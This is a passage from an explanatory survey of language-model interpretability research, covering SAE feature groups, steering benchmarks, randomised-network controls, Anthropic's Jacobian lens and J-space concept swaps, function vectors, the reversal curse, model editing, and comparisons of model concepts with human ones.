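The numbers $u_i$ account for how common each feature is, and $w_{ij}$ measures how directly features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other. $w_{ij}$ is positive for features that activate together and negative for features that exclude each other, such as those for Monday and Tuesday. The method puts strongly connected features in the same group, whether the connection is positive or negative. The researchers found the shapes for temperature and political bias this way. But features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct, and Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until there are tools for finding whole shapes directly.

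### Recovering every value of a concept

Even a good group of features might cover only some of a concept's values. *MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Some methods find a single direction. Others find an affine subspace, a flat region of a few dimensions that passes through the concept's average activation. For ordered concepts such as days, another method fits a smooth curve through the average activation for each value.

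To test a method, the researchers drew random points from the region it had found. They mixed each point $s$ into the model's activation $h$ while the model answered an unrelated request:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha s,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the region represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and different points should lead to different ones. A judge model scored the answers for how clearly they expressed the concept, how fluent they were and how well they followed the request. A diversity score measured how evenly the answers were spread over the concept's values and categories. It is 0 if every answer mentions the same animal, and at most 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so one low score lowers it a lot. These are some of the averages for Gemma 3 1B:

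| Source of the points | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference between averages) | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| SAE features | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Any direction around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspace (factor analysis) | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| No intervention, only a prompt asking for the concept | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The affine subspaces did best overall, and all five methods for finding them scored between 1.54 and 1.59. But points in any direction around the concept's average gave equally diverse answers, so in this small model much of the benefit came from starting from that average. Appapogu and colleagues centred the affine subspaces on the average but not the SAE features, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. Their low score therefore doesn't show that the features' directions are wrong. In the other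 three models, sampling around the average did substantially worse, which suggests that the directions matter more in those models.

For days of the week, the best shape depended on the model. In Gemma 3 27B, a curve through all seven days scored 1.93, ahead of the best affine subspace at 1.84. When the researchers left out some of the days, the curve scored 1.84, the same as the subspace. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full curve scored 1.71, below all five affine methods. This would make sense if the days form a ring in a plane, because a flat subspace can contain the whole ring. The SAE features scored between 0.54 and 1.40 across the four models.

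The subspaces also covered values that were missing from the data. In Gemma 3 1B, the factor analysis subspace produced an average of 72 instances of animals that the method had not been given, compared with 36 for the SAE features. No method's average diversity score for this model reached the maximum, so none recovered every value evenly. In the larger models, asking for the concept worked better on average than any intervention.

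### Whether the division belongs to the model

Gemma seems to represent a word's first letter in one way, which the SAE splits across several features. The linear probe found one direction for S that worked for "short" as well as for other words, and the "short" feature affected the model's spelling only through its component along that direction. Also, if a small dictionary has one feature for a concept and a large one has five for the same model, the number of features can't be a fact about the model alone.

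The brain sciences case is less clear, because Anthropic did not compare its features with a probe. A probe trained on Claude's ratings could test whether one direction also covers the snippets that the named feature missed. If the probe missed them too, the model itself might have several representations, or a curved one like those that word statistics produce. Studying neurons avoids the choice of dictionary size, but a concept can be spread over many neurons too.

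Comparing directions can also be misleading, because a model may write a feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* formalizes this. Let $a_i$ be the vector the model adds for feature $i$, and $b_i$ the vector a later layer uses to read it. The reading is accurate if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is close to 0 for every other feature $j$. This condition does not require $a_i$ and $b_i$ to be similar.

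Take a space of four dimensions and two features:

| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | $(1, 0, 3, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 3)$ |
| Lighthouses | $(0, 1, 3, 0)$ | $(0, 1, 0, 3)$ |

The bridge's reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with the lighthouse's. The same holds with the two features swapped, so a later layer can read both without interference. But the bridge's writing and reading vectors are about 84 degrees apart, while the two features' writing vectors are only 26 degrees apart. A researcher who grouped features by their writing directions would put the bridge and the lighthouse together, and one who compared the bridge's steering direction with its probe might conclude that they belonged to different concepts.

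The paper proves that such arrangements are possible even with very many features, but it doesn't show that trained models use them. The vectors in the example have a length of about 3.2. The paper also proves that the effect disappears if all the lengths are close to 1. In that case, the writing and reading directions nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular.

An SAE's encoder and decoder directions for a feature can differ in the same way, and the theorem implies that neither has to be the feature's one true direction. Absorption can also make them differ. In the bridge example with complete absorption, the general feature's decoder direction is $f_1$ and its encoder direction is $f_1 - f_2$, 45 degrees away, so the feature doesn't activate on the Golden Gate. Chanin and colleagues suggest using such a gap to detect absorption, but they note that it may have other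 causes, and the theorem describes one of them.

### Controls and remedies

Interpretability methods can also find structure in models that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports on SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, these SAEs had similar scores to SAEs from trained models, both on automated ratings of how interpretable their features were and on how well they reconstructed the activations. A high average rating is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found features the model computes with.

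According to *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), however, features found in random networks tend to respond to a single token rather than an abstract concept. Even a random network gives the same token a similar vector each time, so a feature for the token "bridge" would be weak evidence that a model has learned the concept. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Greek is much harder to explain this way, because the names share almost no tokens and random weights would not be expected to give them similar vectors.

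*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses. The paper proposes comparing each result with the same analysis of many randomised networks. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $m$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

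$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks that all score lower, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes, with 100 random networks for each task. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews in every layer of BERT, an older language model, far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. For this task, the random networks kept the trained word vectors and had only their layers randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was highly significant. The trained layers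 therefore add some information, but much of what a probe finds in a later layer may already be present in the word vectors.

Interventions also need controls, because a single intervention can make one part of a mechanism look like the whole. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. With $B$ set to 0, $A$ alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and with $A$ set to 0, $B$ does. A researcher who tried only one of these interventions could conclude that the remaining unit is where the network holds the information. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both matter. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence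 instead of picking one.

Other proposals concern the SAEs themselves. Chanin and colleagues suggest penalties that build groups or hierarchies into the dictionary, so that a general feature and its special cases can be active together without an extra penalty. The SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi built from small groups of directions is a step toward such a dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for basic units in another way or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control in which the language model is fully trained but part of the SAE is not. In one version, the dictionary's directions stay fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE learns. If this version scored about as well as a normal SAE on a test, that test could not show that the normal SAE had learned the right directions.

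## Whether different tasks use the same representation of a concept

A concept that takes up many features could still work as a unit if every task that involves it reads the same ones. An intervention can test this. Take several questions about France, such as its capital, its language and its continent, and replace the model's internal representation of France with that of China, in exactly the same way each time. If the questions share a representation, the answers should become Beijing, Chinese and Asia. (The RAVEL experiments on cities had the opposite aim, which was to change one attribute and leave the others alone.)

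In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a test, run mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### The Jacobian lens

Swapping two concepts requires a vector for each. Gurnee and colleagues looked for vectors that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. A small change to the activation vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, alters the final-layer vectors at that token and every later token $t'$. Because the change is small, its effect is approximately linear and can be described by a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian.

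On any one text, this matrix mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the particular use it is making of the concept there. The researchers therefore averaged it over token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $z_{t'}$ is the final-layer vector at token $t'$, and $N$ is the number of combinations of a prompt $p$, a token $t$ and the same or a later token $t'$.

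Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ takes the place of all the remaining layers. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a probability for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, and "norm" rescales the vector. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, such as "France".

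The correction lets the lens work in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. At the end of "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the averaging in the J-lens favours directions whose effects are consistent across contexts and either grow through the layers or persist over later tokens. This makes the J-lens good at finding shared representations but also biased towards them, because a representation of France that the model used for only one task would tend to disappear in the average.

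### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the activation space has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can produce almost any activation. But only a few of these vectors are strongly active at a time. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of points of the form

$$\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, $S$ is a small set of tokens, and $k$ is usually at most 25. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a subspace, because the sum of two such points may need up to 50 vectors. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point of this form. In the layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured, it accounted for less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would explain.

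### How a swap works

To exchange concept $s$ for concept $t$, the researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and calculate the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two coordinates, an operation written $\sigma$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Suppose the vector for France is $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for China is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $(5.6, 0.8, 2)$. A simple dot product with the China vector gives 4, which would suggest that the activation is about China too. Most of that comes from the overlap between the two vectors. The pseudoinverse allows for the overlap and gives coordinates of 5 for France and 1 for China. After the swap, the activation is

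$$1\,(1,0,0) + 5\,(0.6,0.8,0) + (0,0,2) = (4, 4, 2).$$

The third number, which might represent the grammar of the sentence, stays the same. The researchers make this change at every token in a range of middle layers, using each layer's own vectors.

### One swap for several questions

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of France with its representation of China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each kind of concept and twelve swaps per question. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer for the new concept became the model's top answer.

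This happened in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by type of concept. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, less often for months, rarely for animals, and never for number words. Without the countries, the success rate was 24% (34 of 144 trials).

For countries, this is strong evidence of sharing. The experiment shows that Claude can use a common format for the country when answering the different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) goes slightly too far in arguing that the swap could have changed only one answer if Claude kept a different copy of the country for every type of question. The swap covers every token and many layers, so it would also change several copies if they all had the same format.

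The failures are harder to interpret. They were most common where the original concept's J-lens vector had been only weakly active, and in those cases the model usually still gave the correct answer for the original concept. The vectors for number words were the least active. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may use a shared representation of "seven" that doesn't align with the word's J-lens vector.

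Swaps can work even when the prompt doesn't name the concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider, and swapping its vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this sort, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers did, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal first and then its number of legs. This suggests that the "spider" vector didn't work only because it resembled the vector for "8".

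In another test, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. Only 10 to 15% of the variance of these vectors lay in the J-space, yet swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of prompts, but in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. The part outside the J-space therefore seems to affect the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

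The model's weights are consistent with this. MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions, while the output vectors of single neurons were not amplified this way. A small group of attention heads also specialised in copying J-space content from token to token.

### Tasks that use another representation

The same study also gives good evidence that different tasks do not completely share one representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for example from "Spanish" to "French". When asked to name the language, the model then answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French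 sentence. The word "Spanish" was about equally prominent in the J-lens for all these tasks, so its presence did not show which tasks used it.

Experiments on the number of characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents along a curve, gave a similar result. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with lines of limited width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When asked how many characters a line had, the model put the number into the J-space, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore represents this quantity in at least two ways, and the task determines whether it uses the one in the J-space.

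Instructions can also change one representation without the other. When researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, it activated "python" strongly in the J-space. The instruction barely changed the output of a programming-language probe from which they had removed the J-space component, although real Python code did change that output.

Even within the J-space, two tasks can depend on a concept at different layers. Two versions of a prompt mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The first asked for the country these implied, and the second asked for any other country. Removing the "France" vector from the J-space's earlier layers hardly affected the first task but made the model about five times as likely to wrongly answer "France" in the second. Removing it from the later layers made "France" a less likely answer in both.

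### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on the J-space in general by suppressing it. At each token, they removed the activation's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They did this over narrower or wider bands of layers.

Most predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and open-ended trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held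 the intermediate results.

Multiple-choice exams and trivia questions fall on opposite sides of this division, though both require recalling facts. The exams also list possible answers, which the model can compare. So whether a model needs the shared representation may depend on the form of the question as well as the knowledge involved. The researchers say they can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

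### Single words and several facets

The J-lens's most serious practical limit is that it has vectors only for single tokens. "Golden Gate Bridge" is several tokens, so the lens can at best show some of its pieces, which the reader must then combine. A list of active words also doesn't show how the model relates them to each other.

An extension, the template lens, covers longer words and names. It averages a model's activations at the end of passages written to lead up to a particular word. When Gurnee and colleagues used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer as German instead of Russian. Swaps worked about as well for four-token names as for single tokens. However, this lens sometimes picks up the final answer too early, instead of the intermediate step.

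In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare these findings with their theory of the human brain. In that theory, many specialised processes work largely in isolation until a shared workspace broadcasts one piece of information to all of them. They see the same "global availability" in Claude, where many later computations use one J-space representation. They count this towards a functional kind of consciousness, while Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

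The J-space typically has about 25 active vectors, far more than the three or four items human working memory is usually thought to hold. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that many of these vectors may be facets of a single object or scene. The J-lens readout fits this idea. After reading only the word "shark" in a list, the model also had "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean" active. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were active at any point across all the layers, and one or two at a single layer. A concept in the J-space may therefore be a cluster of word vectors that many tasks can use, rather than a single vector.

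### Results in other models

The evidence from open models is mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B for *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He was convinced that models have some form of shared working memory. In Qwen, swapping the concept the model reported thinking of had a weak positive effect. The experiments across languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

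On Nanda's two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects his questions were too easy. A model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities to reach Paris without first identifying France. Several questions would then share a representation, though of something vaguer than the country. His listed replications don't include swapping one concept across several questions.

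In *JLence*, a personal project that one programmer ran on a Mac, swapping France for China in small Qwen and Gemma models changed the capital, language, continent and currency together. As a control, the project applied the same swap to a question about Germany, which should have had no effect. It had almost none in Qwen2.5-7B, but in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the probability of Beijing as the capital of Germany rose to 0.72, because the edit had replaced something more like "European country" than "France". The project is weak evidence because it used few prompts, but its control is worth copying, since a swap that pushed every question towards China would otherwise look like a shared representation of France. *JLence* also found that swapping Spanish for French made these small models continue the passage in French, so the separate route for continuing a passage in Sonnet 4.5 may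 develop only in larger models.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's choices on a decision task depended little on the J-lens component of its activations. The model's acceptance rate was 0.467, and replacing its activations in layers 19 to 30 with those from another run reduced this to zero. Replacing only the J-lens component left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, while replacing only the remainder reduced it to zero. The experiment tested a single decision rather than several questions about one concept, but it shows that important information can bypass the J-space in a task that doesn't look automatic.

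### Function vectors and concept vectors

Concepts such as "antonym" are relations rather than things, and researchers study them with a different kind of vector, called a function vector. Given the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", a model can infer that it should answer the next word with its opposite. A function vector summarizes such a task and is built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Adding the antonym vector while a model reads only "fast:" makes it answer "slow".

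To choose the heads, researchers first spoil the examples, as in "house → cold", so that they no longer share a relation. They then replace one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar a$ from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ increases:

$$\text{effect}(a) = p(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt},\, a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{spoiled prompt}).$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

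Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether this vector stays the same when the form of the task changes. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B antonym, category and translation tasks, both as open-ended questions in different languages and as multiple-choice questions. The antonym vectors from open-ended questions were similar in English and French, but those from multiple-choice questions resembled the vectors for other multiple-choice tasks, whatever the relation. Choosing the heads from a mixture of formats made little difference, since 89% of the top 100 stayed the same.

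The researchers then ranked heads by a different criterion, how much the similarity between a head's outputs depended on the relation rather than the format. They summed the outputs of the top three heads and called the result a concept vector. Its similarity between languages was 0.8 on average, and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. It sometimes represented the right relation even when the model answered incorrectly.

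Concept vectors also had some effect on behaviour. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts whose examples mixed antonyms with French translations. Adding a concept vector for antonyms steered the models towards antonyms, and concept vectors from French or multiple-choice prompts transferred better than function vectors did. However, concept vectors worked best at ten times their normal strength, and they were much weaker than function vectors when the prompt had no examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extends the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters and distinguishes the vectors that drive a model's answers from those that stay the same across formats.

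This result is weaker evidence against a single shared representation than it may seem, because the right answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, so any vector that produces the answer must also carry the format. A function vector could contain the same component for "antonym" in both formats and still differ greatly between them because the responses take different forms. The evidence against sharing is stronger for "previous" and "next", for which Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector. The models represented "the day after Monday" differently from "the letter after the asterisk", and grouped the tasks by the kind of list or symbol rather than by concept.

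*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a similar dependence on form in mathematics. It uses "concept vector" in a different sense, to mean the average activation on texts about a concept minus the average on other texts. These vectors scored only 0.44 to 0.67 (0.5 is chance) at distinguishing examples of a mathematical structure from other objects, and simple word statistics did as well. Texts about a non-abelian group scored higher for "abelian group" than texts about the integers, which are an abelian group. Vectors taken from other texts or other positions did capture which objects were examples, so the model had information that the vectors from general texts about the concept missed.

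### Facts that work in only one direction

In all these experiments, the model can already do the tasks. When a model learns something new, what it learns in one task often doesn't carry over to another. In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues named one such failure the reversal curse. They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-3 completed a description with the right name 96.7% of the time if the training text had given the description first. If the name had come first, it almost never did, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

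The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This may be partly because people rarely write about Tom Cruise's mother without mentioning him first. That explanation can't account for the results with invented facts, because the researchers controlled the training text.

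The model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it is capable of the inference. Geva and colleagues' account of recall may explain why reversing a fact learned in training is harder. If early layers add attributes to the vector for a name, training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer" may teach the model what to add at "Hawthorne" without changing what it adds at "*Abyssal Melodies*".

In 2025, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash could reverse facts given in its prompt but generally not facts it had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Adding inferences that the model had drawn from those facts to the training data largely solved the problem. In the same year, Wang and Sun traced the reversal curse partly to transformers representing an entity differently when they read its name than when they have to predict it. A training design that operates on whole concepts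 overcame the curse in their experiments. Both remedies suggest that the failure comes from how models learn facts, not from an unavoidable limit on what they can represent.

### Edits that do not spread

Model editing changes some of a model's weights to replace one fact. If the model used a single representation of that fact for every task, the edit would also change its answers to questions that depend on the fact. For example, after an edit that gives Britain a new prime minister, the model should also give a new answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is.

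*MQuAKE*, a 2023 benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues, tests whether a model can use an edited fact to answer questions that need two to four steps. With the best editing methods, GPT-J gave the new fact more than 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that depended on that fact was below 10%. Before editing, its accuracy on the original questions was about 43%. *RippleEdits*, another 2023 benchmark, found similar failures, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

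These failures don't contradict the successful country swaps. A J-space swap changes a result that later layers are about to read, whereas an edit changes one of the places where the model looks up the fact. If another question leads to a different lookup, the model still retrieves the old fact, even if both lookups write their results in the same format.

Newer methods that change the training text work better than those that edit a few selected weights. In 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared several ways of implanting false facts and tested whether models used those facts in related questions, including estimates several steps removed. Models still failed to do so when the facts were implanted by editing weights directly. Training on many synthetic documents that treated a fact as true often succeeded, and the implanted facts were then hard to distinguish from real ones using probes.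 Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and their representations differed noticeably from those of real facts.

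## How the content of model concepts compares with that of human ones

A model could use one representation of the Golden Gate Bridge for every task, and that representation could still lack much of what people know about the bridge, such as how it looks in fog or how it feels to walk across it in the wind. Psychologists can't inspect people's concepts directly, so they have developed tests that rely only on people's answers. Researchers can give the same tests to language models, including closed ones whose activations outsiders can't see.

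### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

In an odd-one-out test, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The instructions don't say how to compare them, so the third object supplies the context for comparing any two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common.

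The next step is to find a short list of numbers for each object that predicts the choices. Each number is zero or more and measures how much of some property the object has. If $x_i$ is the list for object $i$, the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the probability that a participant picks $k$ as the odd one out is

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j} + e^{x_i\cdot x_k} + e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}.$$

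Suppose objects have values for two properties, food and drink. A tomato has the values $(1.5, 0)$, milk and wine both have $(1, 1.5)$, and a table has $(0, 0)$. Among the tomato, milk and the table, the tomato and milk have a similarity of 1.5 and the table has a similarity of 0 to both, so the table is the odd one out with a probability of 0.69. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have a similarity of 3.25, and the tomato becomes the odd one out with a probability of 0.74, even though its similarity to milk is still 1.5.

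Fitting starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make the actual choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the size of the numbers pushes most of them to zero, much as in an SAE. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values. These dimensions summarise a participant's choices and don't necessarily match any direction in a model's activation space.

### Sixty-six dimensions in models and people

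In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. GPT-3.5 received each object's name and a description, and Gemini received photographs. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each model judged about 4.7 million of them, to match a dataset of choices from 12,340 people.

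The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model because an earlier study had found 66 in people, so the equal numbers are not a finding. They did observe that further dimensions added little.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the group's own new choices (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible accuracy, given how much repeated choices vary | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
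| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed per object to explain most choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

People, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. People also had dimensions for red, white, black and several shapes. GPT-3.5 had none for colour or shape, but it distinguished frozen treats from hot drinks and wild animals from livestock. Gemini had a few for shape, such as roundness, but none for red or black, although it was given the photographs.

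GPT-3.5's choices differed from people's partly because the two were tested differently. People saw a picture of a particular red object, while GPT-3.5 read a general definition that might not mention colour. Its choices were closer to people's when it read descriptions of the pictures.

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They tested whether scenes with similar values on the 66 dimensions produced similar brain activity. GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. The match was closest in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. But neither model had judged these scenes, so the researchers estimated each scene's values from CLIP's features, using a regression fitted to the original objects. The brain results therefore depend partly on what CLIP represents,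 which makes them weaker evidence about GPT-3.5 than a comparison with its own activations would be.

### Answers and activations

A model's answers match its activations only moderately. In Llama 3.1 8B, Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarities implied by the model's choices and the similarities of its activation vectors. Both sets of similarities agreed about equally well with human ones (0.51 and 0.49). *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models to predict human choices. The accuracy of these predictions stayed below 67.67%, the limit set by disagreement between people.

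A model's answers to different tasks may not reflect a single structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the similarities between concepts implied by GPT-3's odd-one-out choices with similarities calculated from the concepts' features. The choices accounted for 82% of the variation in the feature-based similarities when people had listed the features, but for less than half when GPT-3 had supplied them. This fits the evidence that different tasks can draw on different representations, though GPT-3 is now a very old model. Du and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human ones on a small set of 2,171 triplets, and the two still differed noticeably.

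### Senses and movement

The missing colour dimensions suggest a more specific test of how strongly each word relates to a particular sense or part of the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Seven of the scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, didn't ask about a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of one's own body, and five concerned actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso. The models had replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how human beings experience each word.

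The benchmark was how well two individual people agree. On the general scales, the models showed no sign of falling short of it in 16 of 28 comparisons. This dropped to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and GPT-4 accounted for all six.

Xu and colleagues also combined all the scales of each kind and compared which words were close to each other for models and for people. For the two OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The gap for movement is more consistent across the models than the gap for the senses. People may write less about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

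GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained only on text. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that the correlation with human ratings of how visual a word is rose from 0.27 in GPT-3.5 to 0.76 in GPT-4. For actions with the feet and legs, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. The image-trained models generally improved more on scales that were more closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relationship explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM 2 to Gemini.

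GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, so images may not explain its closer agreement with human ratings. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o mini accepts images, but Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, found a correlation of $-0.08$ between its visual ratings and human ones. Image training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for GPT-4's level of agreement.

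The same experiment suggests that some of the gap comes from how models express what they have learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words. On a separate test set, agreement between the model's overall arrangement of words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The ratings were only numbers, and the model had to rely on information it already had for words outside the training set. The improvement depended on the format of the training data, since training on questions and answers about the same kinds of experience improved the ratings much less.

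### What newer models mention without being asked

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on abstract words such as "justice", which people often connect with feelings and experiences. In the main experiment, each model gave four answers when asked what came to mind for each of 293 words. Another model then sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations.

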